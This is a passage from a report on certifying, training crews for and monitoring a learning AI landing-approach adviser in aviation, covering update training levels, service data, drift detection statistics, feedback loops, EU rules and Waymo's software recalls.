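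| D | Manoeuvres in a real-time simulator | Simulated flight covering the differences | Advice comes three seconds before the crew must act, instead of six |
| E | High-fidelity simulator or the aircraft | Full proficiency check | The adviser starts the go-around itself |

### Notices, briefings and simulator sessions

The FAA accepts a notice alone, which it calls Level A, if safety would not suffer when pilots never read it or forget it, or if the difference is obvious and easy to accommodate. One of its sample Level A entries is for guidance bars that start at 12 degrees instead of 8. Raising the adviser's speed warning from 15 knots to 20 needs at least a briefing and a short test, because pilots can see the bars but encounter the new warning limit only as silence between 15 and 20 knots. A pilot who has forgotten the notice will misread that silence.

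Retraining the system causes a more basic problem, because the FAA's method starts from a list of differences. The manufacturer would have to derive that list from its comparison of the two versions and write it in terms pilots can use. For example, a crew can act on "Expect about twice as many go-around calls on wet runways with a tailwind", but not on "Improved performance".

Simulator time also limits how often the adviser can change. Suppose an airline has 1,000 pilots and an update requires a four-hour session for each two-pilot crew. Training everyone would take 2,000 simulator hours, or 100 days on one simulator running 20 hours a day. With quarterly updates, the next version would arrive after 91 days, before the training was finished. The manufacturer could save changes at Level D or E for one release a year, timed to fit the recurrent sessions. If an urgent fix needed simulator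 training, the airline could switch off the affected function until its crews had completed it.

### Who decides that a change needs training

The manufacturer proposes the training and tests. The board accepts them or sets stricter requirements, then publishes the minimum levels in a report. Each airline adapts these to its fleet, and an FAA inspector approves the resulting programme. In Europe, EASA approves the minimum pilot training as part of the operational suitability data that accompany a type certificate.

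Under this arrangement, a board could miss some AI updates because its work typically starts with an application for a new or changed type certificate. If the manufacturer classed a retrained adviser as a minor change, the board might never see it. A change plan approved in advance could prevent this by assigning a training level to each permitted change and setting a rule for raising that level if the comparison tests give unexpected results.

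Small changes can also add up. The FAA tells manufacturers to choose a base aircraft that shows the combined effect of changes over a design's life. For the adviser, the natural base is the version on which a pilot last had a full training session. If each of five updates raises the warning limit by one knot, a notice may seem sufficient each time, but a pilot who missed the notices faces the same five-knot change that needed a briefing in the earlier example.

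Training also has to support the safety assessment. The FAA asks manufacturers to give the board the information behind any claim that a pilot's response makes a failure less severe. Suppose bad landing advice would be hazardous, but the manufacturer classes it as only major because pilots judge every approach for themselves. Crews must then keep practising that judgement, whichever version of the system is installed.

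### Using service data to shape the syllabus

Traditional recurrent training repeats a fixed list of manoeuvres. In competency-based training, instructors assess broader abilities, such as decision-making and manual control of the flight path, across different situations. Evidence-based training draws those situations from accident reports, flight recordings and observations in the cockpit. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, published a manual for evidence-based training in 2013. The manual's three-year programme includes some topics in every session, some once a year and some once in the three years.

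This training method suits a changing adviser because crews who can judge a landing approach for themselves can use that skill with every version. Its timetable fits less well, because with quarterly updates, a topic covered once every three years would come up again 12 versions later. Service data also take time to collect, so experience with version 3 might shape the training of crews who already fly with version 6. Instructors should therefore cover the adviser in every session and include some landing approaches on which its advice is wrong.

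### Old expectations, old habits and fading skills

An improvement to a system can be useless to a pilot who still expects the old performance. This was one factor in the crash of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 near Kegworth, England, on 8 January 1989, which killed 47 of the 126 people on board. A fan blade had broken in the left engine, and the crew shut down the right one. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (1990) found that the captain rarely looked at the engine vibration gauges because he had found them unreliable on other aircraft. The gauges on this variant were reliable, and they showed which engine was vibrating. The two pilots had 76 hours on the 737-400 between them, and neither had trained for it in a simulator because the UK did not have one for that variant. The accident had other causes too.

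People learn when to overrule an AI system, and an update can make what they learned wrong. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this. Participants repeatedly chose between accepting an AI system's recommendation and solving the problem themselves, and they gradually learned where the system made mistakes. The researchers then raised the system's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the new version made errors in cases the old one had handled correctly, the people and the system together did worse than before.

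The participants were online workers doing an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not apply to pilots. The measure that the researchers proposed is still useful:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In the earlier comparison of two versions of the adviser, compatibility is 98,700 ÷ 99,000, or 99.7%. But if all 300 regressions involved strong tailwinds on wet runways, compatibility in those conditions would be 70% at best. Pilots who had learned to rely on the adviser there would need to unlearn the habit, so the manufacturer should calculate compatibility separately for each situation.

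**Loss of skill.** In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their manual control remained mostly intact, even when they seldom practised it, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) did find weaker manual control among pilots who land less often. In a test of 126 airline pilots, long-haul pilots flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots, who land more often. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

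A medical study is closer to the adviser's case, because the AI system helps with a judgement. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth that can become cancerous in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction, but in only 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. The comparison used 1,443 examinations. One pilot's check would supply far fewer approaches, so an airline would have to pool many pilots' approaches without the adviser to detect a similar decline.

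### Showing pilots what the system has learned

A display might keep crews up to date with a system that changes between flights, which a briefing cannot do. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes one for an air taxi, developed with NASA funding. The software compares positions from satellite navigation, a laser scanner and motion sensors, because tall buildings can disturb the satellite signal. It sorts each disagreement into one of four ranges. It never alerts the pilot in the lowest range and always does in the highest. In the two middle ranges, it learns from the pilot, becoming more likely to repeat alerts the pilot accepts and less likely to repeat those the pilot rejects.

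A bar for each sensor shows the result, with red where the system will give an alert and green where it will not. The pilot can therefore see what the software has learned before it gives an alert. If the pilot does not respond to an alert within five seconds, the software can switch to a more reliable sensor by itself.

The researchers first checked a formal model of the design and found that, if the pilot failed to respond, the modelled system could keep using an unreliable sensor although a reliable one was available. They then trained the software with a script in place of a pilot, giving it a point when its decision matched the scripted preference and taking one away when it did not. They report that, in a flight simulator, the trained software gave alerts that matched the pilot's preferences and switched sensors without help.

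These results show little more than that such a system can be built. The paper gives no success rate. It lists the pilot's preferences for two levels of error on each of three sensors, but only two of those six entries agree with the rule the scripted pilot followed, so it is unclear which preferences the software was meant to learn. No human pilot took part, so it is also unclear whether the display helps anyone. One test would be to let the software learn for a few months, show the display to half of a group of pilots, and ask all of them to predict when the next alert will come.

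The reward is a further weakness, because the software learns what the pilot accepts, and the pilot may be wrong. The software always gives an alert within a certain range, which limits the damage, and an approach adviser that learns would need a similar range. The adviser's display could read "Warns above 17 knots (15 when you last trained)". That works when only one number has changed. If retraining had changed thousands of weights, the display could only show examples of approaches where the advice now differed.

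### What EASA asks for in training

In Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, EASA asks manufacturers to state what training and skills they assume users have. They must identify any new competencies users need, assess the risk that users will lose existing skills, and reduce that risk through training. Organisations that operate AI systems should adapt their training and ensure that users' licences and certificates take account of AI. EASA also wants awareness training for everyone from top management to examiners and government inspectors, covering topics such as basic AI concepts, human factors and information security. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) also lists human factors among the subjects of the draft rules.

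These provisions cover the right risks, and the requirement on skill loss is especially valuable because a manufacturer could otherwise leave the problem to airlines. But they do not specify how much practice is enough or which updates call for new training. A pilot could complete a good course on machine learning and still not know that last month's update had changed the speed warning. To prevent this, EASA would need something like the FAA's graded levels, with AI updates as an explicit trigger.

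### Licensing the AI as if it were a pilot

In the same paper, EASA mentions a more radical possibility for the longer term: licensing an AI system. Like a pilot, the system would take examinations, gain supervised experience and return for checks. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) suggests that when software takes over a task that people need a licence to do, regulators should start from what the licence tests and work out how to assess the same qualities in the software.

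The idea is attractive for learning systems because examiners don't trace a pilot's decisions to individual brain cells, and pilots don't lose their licences for learning from experience. Professional examinations also provide ready-made tests. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that researchers have tested language models on US medical and legal licensing examinations, but that control tasks need more dynamic tests than written questions.

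A licence test is too short to show that a pilot's failure rate is low. By the earlier zero-failure calculation, 20 good approaches in front of an examiner show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. A US airline pilot needs 1,500 hours of experience, but even that many hours without a failure would show only that the rate is below 1 in 500 hours. The reference rate for a minor failure is stricter, at 1 in 1,000 hours.

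Such short tests work for people because examiners already know a great deal about people. Someone who lands well in a crosswind will almost certainly notice a lorry on the runway, so nobody has to test for it. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* warns that licences take many abilities for granted, including physical capabilities and a certain maturity. A neural network could pass the crosswind test and then fail because the runway markings had been repainted. Examiners would have to test it for the abilities they assume in a person, and they have no complete list of those abilities.

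As *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) points out, the variety among human operators gives some protection against a fleet-wide failure but makes it impractical to test every operator in depth. If 1% of pilots misjudge a certain kind of approach, and their mistakes are independent, both pilots in a crew will misjudge it once in 10,000 times. Two copies of one network will make the same mistake every time. But engineers can test one copy on 30,000 approaches overnight, and the result holds for every copy. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* therefore argues that software methods are more suitable than licensing for now. An adviser that learned separately on each aircraft would have the drawbacks of both pilots and identical copies, because engineers would have to test every adviser and they could still share flaws from their common origin.

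The FAA objects to comparing an AI system to a crew member. Its roadmap includes the principle "Avoid Personification" and says that an AI system cannot be a copilot or part of crew resource management, the practice by which crews share information and check each other's work. When automation takes over a task, responsibility moves from the operator to the designer, and calling the AI a colleague can obscure that. It can also mislead pilots into expecting human kinds of error or thinking that they can reason with the system. EASA uses such language, proposing "human-AI resource management" by analogy with crew resource management. The two agencies are closer in practice than their language suggests, because EASA still makes the applicant responsible for designing a system that minimises the resulting errors.

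The FAA's objection is a good reason not to call an approval a licence or hold the system responsible for its mistakes, but it is no argument against examining equipment periodically.

### Re-examining the system

A fixed network will give the same answers each time it is run on the same test, so a periodic examination has to use new cases. The example fleet makes about 219,000 approaches in six months, and engineers could draw a fresh test from them to see whether the operation had drifted from the original evidence. For an adviser that keeps notes, they would need to copy the notes from each aircraft and test them together with the network. For one that learns in flight, they would also need to limit how far it could change before the next examination.

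Aviation's practice of building experience under supervision can also apply to the adviser. After a period of shadow operations, in which its advice is recorded but hidden from the crew, the adviser could at first show advice only for dry runways. Its advice for wet runways would stay hidden until there was a long enough record of it. Pilots' existing recurrent checks could test the crew together with the current version of the adviser, and include at least one approach on which the advice is bad.

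An authority could also approve a learning adviser for six months at a time and require the manufacturer to pass a new examination before each renewal. If the manufacturer failed, the aircraft would return to the last approved version, so crews would need to have practised with that version as well.

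## Collecting and using feedback from service

Between examinations, engineers can learn how well the approach adviser works only from ordinary flights. Aviation has several established ways to collect that evidence, but none was designed for equipment whose behaviour changes from month to month.

### What each channel can show

In flight-data monitoring, an airline collects recordings from routine flights and uses software to find events such as an approach flown too fast. EASA notes that the rules require this for some categories of large aeroplane, as part of the airline's safety management. It is voluntary in the United States, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Because the monitoring covers uneventful flights too, it can supply the total number of flights needed to calculate a failure rate. But a recording of a go-around cannot show whether the crew followed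 the adviser, the control tower or their own judgement.

Voluntary reports can supply the reasons. The best-known scheme, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the way into Washington and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. Their company told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts. The reporting system opened in April 1976 and now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. From over 2.3 million reports in total, NASA's analysts have issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA's *ASRS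 Database Online* cautions that the agency does not verify the reports, so they can reveal a hazard but cannot show how common it is.

*Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (Poralla, 2026) lists the people in the EU who must report certain events that pose a significant risk, including captains, air traffic controllers, maintenance staff who release aircraft to service, and people who design or manufacture aircraft and parts. If an AI system gives bad advice and the pilots reject it, that might not fit any event on the official list of reportable events. Regulators could make such cases reportable by adding seriously wrong AI advice to the list, whether or not the crew followed it.

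Accident investigation is the most thorough source of feedback but has the fewest cases. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, among 38.7 million flights worldwide in 2025. Investigators make recommendations based on their findings, and EASA received 39 of these in 2025, according to AIN's *EASA* (2026).

Airlines also pool their data, because a pattern may be too faint for a single airline to notice. The US programme, ASIAS, began in 2007 and holds millions of records from hundreds of operators, according to NBAA's *Safety Data Sharing*. *Introduction to Data4Safety (D4S)* (Kinders, 2025) describes the newer European programme. Its founding airlines and the first group to join them fly about 1,935 aircraft, compared with a European commercial fleet of 6,623.

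### Protecting the people who report

All these channels except accident investigation depend heavily on people cooperating when they might have made a mistake. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA asked NASA to run the US reporting scheme because the FAA's enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting a scheme it ran itself. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter, and the FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. European law follows a similar principle called just culture, which Poralla summarises as no punishment for honest mistakes, but accountability for gross negligence and intentional acts.

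An AI adviser makes this protection more important. Its log would record every time a captain overruled it, including the times the adviser turned out to be right. If captains fear that their employer will use the log against them, some will follow advice they believe is wrong. That would make flights less safe and corrupt the data, because experienced pilots would appear to agree with bad advice. Just-culture rules should therefore cover the adviser's log as well as pilots' written reports.

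### How a finding becomes a binding order

When a defect makes an aircraft type unsafe, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, modify or restrict the aircraft. Under EASA's guidance, the manufacturer collects and analyses service data, investigates anything that looks dangerous and reports it. If EASA determines that the condition is unsafe, it decides what operators must do and by when, and issues the directive.

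Before issuing an airworthiness directive, the FAA normally publishes a proposal and invites comments. In April 2025, for example, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2025) proposed to replace a 2020 directive on certain Airbus A350s. In an emergency, the FAA can issue a directive without a proposal.

US law provides for a directive when an unsafe condition in one product is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. That works for a learned system if aircraft share the same version, because every aircraft with version 2 of the adviser has the same flaw. If the adviser learns separately on each of 200 aircraft, there may be 200 different networks, and a flaw in one is little evidence of a flaw in the others. The authority could order airlines to switch off every adviser. It could also use a test to define which ones are affected, such as requiring airlines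 to run 50 stored approaches through each adviser and disable any adviser that gives dangerous advice on any of them.

EASA handles problems that are too broad for a directive through its European safety plan. Poralla explains that an issue qualifies for the plan only if it affects more than one product type, organisation or country. The plan would cover pilots becoming too reliant on AI advice across several manufacturers' products, while a flaw in one company's adviser would call for a directive.

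### What the record must contain

EASA wants AI systems to record data for the airline's safety management, the manufacturer's continuing assessment of its product, and accident investigation. Only accident investigation requires memory that survives a crash. The recording should start automatically and contain enough detail to establish when the system departed from its expected behaviour, how badly, and what its inputs and outputs were at the time. For a system that changes, engineers also need to know which version produced the output.

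| What to record | Example for the approach adviser | What engineers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and learned state | Version 3, with its weights and stored notes as they stood before the approach | Link an error to the network that made it |
| Inputs | Speed, wind and runway report as the adviser received them | Replay the approach on the ground |
| Advice | "Continue", shown six seconds before the crew had to act | Distinguish wrong advice from late advice |
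| User's action | Pilots went around four seconds later | Separate the adviser's errors from the crew's |
| Outcome | Aircraft landed with 400 metres of runway left | Judge whether the advice was sound |
| Conditions | Wet runway, nine-knot tailwind, co-pilot new to the type | Find where and with whom errors cluster |

Storage is a minor problem for a small network. If the adviser has 50,000 weights of four bytes each, a complete copy takes 0.2 MB, and saving one for each of the example fleet's 1,200 daily approaches would produce 240 MB a day. With a billion weights, the fleet would produce 4.8 TB a day, and it would be more practical to reconstruct versions from a training log, which deterministic learning makes possible.

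A draft European standard on logging for AI, *prEN 18229-1*, has separate clauses for events that help to analyse hazardous situations, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events for monitoring after release. The adviser could log a possible substantial modification whenever its advice on a fixed set of test approaches shifts by more than an agreed amount.

### How long a worsening stays hidden

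EASA asks manufacturers to choose metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods before release, so that service data can show whether the assumptions behind the design still hold. The evaluation period depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose the adviser's serious errors rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 flights, with one approach per flight. Over 90,000 flights, engineers would expect 9 errors at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If the errors are independent, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, in which λ is the expected number and k the number that occurs:

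P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

At the old rate, the chance of 15 or more errors is 4.1%. An alarm set at 15 therefore meets the usual 5% limit on false alarms for a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. At the new rate, the chance of reaching 15 is 79%, so the test would usually detect the change.

The example fleet takes 75 days to make 90,000 flights, and by then crews would have received seriously wrong advice about 18 times. An airline with only ten of the aircraft would need just over four years to make as many flights. EASA counted more than 7.7 million European flights in 2024, and if all of them used the adviser, it would take four or five days. If the adviser learns separately on each aircraft, engineers cannot assume that one aircraft's errors are evidence about another's. Detecting the change on a single aircraft would take 41 years at six approaches a day.

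These figures assume that engineers hear about every error. If crews report only half, the test needs about 180,000 flights, or 150 days for the example fleet, and about 36 serious errors would occur in that time.

The share that crews report also has to stay the same, but reporting rates vary a good deal. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) shows voluntary reports from US Air Force transport and tanker operations falling 21%, from 688 in fiscal year 2024 to a projected 543 in 2025. NASA's intake rose from an average of 8,841 reports a month in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*, to about 11,000 in 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). The same review shows reports to the foundation's own programme falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation lists seasonal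 effects and better safety among the possible causes, but accepts that members may be reporting less.

Such a shift can hide a real problem. Suppose the share of the adviser's errors that people report falls by 21% just as the errors double. Over 180,000 flights, engineers would expect 14 reports instead of the 18 expected with steady reporting, and the chance of an alarm would drop from 79% to about 45%. Where possible, engineers should count errors from automatic recordings and use reports to explain them.

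### Looking for drift in the inputs

Errors are rare, but every approach supplies inputs, so engineers can detect a change in the inputs much sooner than a change in the error rate. If the share of wet runways rose from 20% to 30%, they would need about 110 independent approaches to detect it, with the same 5% limit and 80% chance of detection. The fleet makes that many in little more than two hours. In practice the approaches would not be independent, and a detector that ignored the weather would raise an alarm whenever there was a spell of rain.

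*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf (2026)* tested five common drift detectors on census records over simulated 30-day periods. One of them, the population stability index, is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence used to check test data. It often raised false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 records. The whole fleet collects 200 approaches in four hours, but a single aircraft needs 33 days. This longer wait is another drawback of letting each aircraft learn separately.

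The same study found that correcting for multiple tests reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive. If engineers test the adviser separately in 12 situations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 12, but detecting a doubled error rate then takes roughly 180,000 approaches in each situation instead of 90,000. Even if all 12 situations were equally common, the fleet would need almost five years to collect that many. Engineers could base alarms on the overall error rate and use the separate situations mainly for diagnosis, but they would then detect a problem confined to one rare situation very late.

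The inputs can also change without making the advice worse. Researchers distinguish *virtual drift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, from *real drift*, in which the right answer changes. More wet runways would be virtual drift. If the airline fitted new brakes that needed more distance to stop the aircraft, an approach that was once acceptable might no longer be, which would be real drift.

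*What Changed?* (2026) compares how well detectors find drift and identify its type. ADWIN, a widely used detector that watches a model's error rate, missed 60% of the changes in one artificial data stream and took between 56 and 5,320 observations to detect the rest. The researchers' own monitor had no false alarms or misses and always identified the type correctly, but it took longer to detect changes. They tested it only on artificial streams with ten runs each, and ten runs without an error are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. The paper also tests a method whose limit on false alarms holds however often engineers check the results, which may be more useful for aviation. This method added about 20% to the delay. If engineers instead repeat an ordinary 5% test every week as data accumulate, the chance of a false alarm rises well above 5%.

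Engineers also have to decide how late an alarm can be and still count as a success. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) scores an alarm as true only if it comes within a maximum delay after the change, and counts further alarms in that window as repeats. For the adviser, the safety assessment should set the maximum delay. If the assessment allows ten extra serious errors before someone notices the change, and the error rate has risen by 1 in 10,000 flights, the limit is 100,000 flights, or 83 days. The 75-day test meets this limit, but the 150-day test, with half the errors unreported, does not.

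### From an alert to a fleet notice

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In the previous three years, the FAA's risk software had flagged 874 incidents at the airport for review, but the reviewers had classed none of them as a mid-air collision risk.

If the adviser's error count reached 15, engineers would first replay those 15 approaches through the exact version that was on board, then compare the records with the possible causes.

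| Possible cause | What the records would show | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a new version | The old version gives the right advice on the same inputs | Return to the old version |
| Faulty sensor | Errors cluster on a few aircraft whose sensors disagree | Repair the sensors and discard the data |
| Virtual drift | Errors cluster in conditions that used to be rare | Restrict use in those conditions and collect test data |
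| Real drift | Both versions give advice that used to be right | Restrict use, relabel the data and retrain |
| More complete reporting | Reports have risen but errors in the recordings have not | Reset the expected number of reports |

The manufacturer should limit the harm without waiting for the diagnosis. If 11 of the 15 errors occurred on wet runways with a tailwind, it could ask airlines that same day to switch off the adviser in those conditions. Crews can land without it, so they would lose little. Returning to the old version takes longer and helps only if the new version is at fault. If the errors came from a change of brakes, for example, version 1 would be just as wrong as version 2.

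The manufacturer would then tell every airline that uses the adviser which versions are affected, which conditions to avoid and what pilots should expect to see. Airlines can usually choose whether to follow a manufacturer's notice, so if the condition was unsafe, the authority would make the notice mandatory by issuing a directive. To avoid arguments during an emergency, the manufacturer and the authority should agree beforehand on the count that triggers a restriction and on who has the power to order it at night or over a weekend.

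### How feedback can mislead

Even complete records are a biased sample, because the adviser influences what happens next. Suppose it recommends a go-around 1,000 times, and the pilots comply 900 times and land anyway 100 times. The records show how a landing turned out only for those 100 approaches, which were presumably the ones that looked safest to the pilots. If 98 of those landings are uneventful, that doesn't show that 98% of all the recommendations were unnecessary.

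Hiding the advice on a random 1% of approaches and recording what the pilots do without it would give less biased evidence. The fleet would collect about 4,380 such approaches a year, but if the adviser calls for a go-around only 2% of the time, only about 88 of them would involve a go-around call. Flights without the advice would also lose whatever protection it offers, so this is acceptable only while the adviser is a second opinion and the simple monitor continues to give its own warnings.

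Pilots also report some errors more readily than others. A needless go-around uses extra fuel and time, and the crew may have to explain it. Bad advice to continue is easy to overlook if the landing goes well. Suppose there are 100 errors of each kind, and crews report 60% of the needless go-arounds but only 10% of the bad advice to continue. Engineers would receive 60 reports that the adviser was too cautious and 10 that it was too permissive. If they retrained it to reduce complaints, it would become more permissive and therefore more dangerous.

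Over several rounds of retraining, these biases can form a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. For example, suppose the adviser sets the limit for its speed warning at the highest excess speed seen in uneventful landings, and crews who trust it sometimes land one knot above the current limit. Each retraining then raises the limit by a knot. After five rounds the limit has risen from 15 knots to 20, and the data appeared to support each increase.

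The log of advice helps break the loop, because engineers can identify the approaches that the adviser influenced and give them less weight in training. They should also keep a reference set from before the adviser entered service, with answers from experts who never saw its advice. If the retrained adviser becomes more tolerant on that set, the engineers need a better justification than recent successful landings.

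### What European law requires about feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable mitigation measures. The article gives no test for whether they have done enough. Aviation rules must take this part of the Act into account.

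The article's wording does not clearly cover a learned system that engineers retrain on the ground, because such a system does not keep learning in service. Yet the feedback loop in the speed-warning example is the same whether the retraining happens on board or in an office. Article 10(2)(f) is broader and requires developers to examine their training data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, quotes this provision on a slide about the ethics-based assessment of AI, but in aviation the loop is at least as much a matter of engineering safety as of ethics.

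EASA's draft rules would exclude online learning. This would prevent feedback loops from developing in flight, but a slower loop could still develop through retraining. EASA's guidance offers some protection against the slower loop, because manufacturers must record data that show whether the inputs still match the original assumptions. These data would reveal a gradual rise in landing speeds, but only if engineers keep comparing them with the original distribution. If they update the baseline every year, each year's rise will look small.

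In September 2026, EASA suggested that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after release. If a system is retrained on service data, authorities should also ask which of those data the system influenced.

### Who may see the data

The detection calculations support sharing as much data as possible, but pilots and airlines have good reasons to object. Anyone with a roster can identify the crew from an entry that gives the aircraft, the date and the learned state. If the adviser keeps notes on each captain, its learned state is personal data. NASA protects reporters by removing identifying details, but removing the version and learned state as well would make a report about a changing system much less useful.

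A trusted intermediary can resolve part of this conflict. The European programme already uses an outside company to run its data platforms. Such a company could replace each version and learned state with a code and keep the key, so that analysts could group errors by network without learning who was flying. If the analysts found a cluster of errors, they could ask the company to contact the airline. Many airlines have a similar agreement with their pilots' union that allows only a few named people to link a recording to a crew.

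Pilots are more likely to accept such arrangements if they help design them. Kinders lists the European Cockpit Association among the programme's founding members, and the programme forbids using its data for targeted oversight of an individual or organisation. It also applies a "rule of three". Such rules generally withhold a result unless at least three organisations contributed to it, so that nobody can work out whose data it reflects. The adviser is most likely to meet conditions outside its tests at the mountain airport with steep approaches, but a rule of three could hide results from that airport if only two airlines fly there. The intermediary should therefore be free to warn those airlines privately.

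For commercial reasons, an airline may not want competitors to know how often its crews abandon a landing, and a manufacturer may not want to reveal how its network works. The European programme rules out commercial purposes, which could well prevent a manufacturer from using the pooled recordings to train a product it sells. The manufacturer would then have to negotiate training data with each airline separately.

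Detecting a problem requires airlines to disclose much less than training does. For the 90,000-flight test, each airline needs to report only how many approaches its crews flew with each version and how many serious errors occurred. The US programme has worked similarly. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, airlines' data stayed on private servers, and analysts queried them for combined results with the identities removed. An authority could make such counts a condition of approval for any adviser whose errors matter to safety, and require the full recording only when an approach ends in a serious error. At the original error rate, the example fleet would have to hand over about 44 of its 438,000 recordings a year.

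## Applying the aviation approach to AI systems outside aircraft

Aviation's methods depend on conditions that the industry built up over decades and that other industries may not have. Six of them matter most for a system that changes:

- The function is bounded. The approach adviser does one job, so engineers can list the conditions in which it must work and the ways it can fail.
- Change is slow enough for testing and crew training to keep up.
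- The authority knows who operates every aircraft.
- The users have passed training and checks.
- Manufacturers and crews must report certain failures.
- An authority can ground a fleet.

Driverless taxis meet most of these conditions. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT meet very few, although a narrow product built on the same model may meet more.

### One driver in thousands of cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, provides over half a million trips a week, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Waymo designs the driving software, owns the cars and runs the service, so it is clearly the operator. One update can change how the whole fleet drives. Evidence also accumulates quickly. The approach adviser needed 30,000 failure-free trials, and Waymo's fleet completes that many trips in about ten hours.

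*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, describes a fault introduced by a software update in August 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking school buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. Testing the new predictions on their own could have missed the fault, because it arose from their interaction with the older feature.

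The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo approved a fix 38 days later, and every affected car had it by 17 November. That is fast by aviation's standards, but the fix may not have been sufficient. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. In November 2026, almost a year after the last car received the update, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 cars to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School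 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

### The freeway pause of November 2026

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction followed a similar course. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and on 18 May seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

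*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one, three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101. In a separate case, a car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, though the order did not require it to.

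Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the closed lanes. But the clusters show the drawback of running the same software in every car, because seven cars may all misread the same row of cones.

The number of trips is also a poor measure of how well the cars handle closures. Eleven incidents in 40 days, at half a million trips a week, is about one incident per 260,000 trips. The cars failed at about 1 in 90 closed lanes if they met 1,000 in that time, but at about 1 in 9,000 if they met 100,000. The DMV would need the number of closures to tell these cases apart, and it should count ten cars passing the same cones as little more than one test.

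For now, Waymo's remedy is to keep its cars off freeways, which narrows their operational design domain, while continuing service on surface streets. The adviser's manufacturer would want a similar restriction after a cluster of errors on wet runways. Waymo's restriction shows that an authority can limit a fleet without grounding it.

### Who approves an update to a driverless car

No US federal authority approves new car designs before sale, whereas the FAA does approve aircraft designs. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA acts afterwards if it finds a defect. In both the school-bus and the construction-zone cases, Waymo's Field Safety Committee chose the immediate response, and its Safety Board later decided to conduct a recall. Such a recall may not require a garage visit. Waymo filed the school-bus recall 23 days after the last car had received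 the fix. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a November recall over intersections where police direct traffic also came after the update, which Waymo had completed on 6 November.

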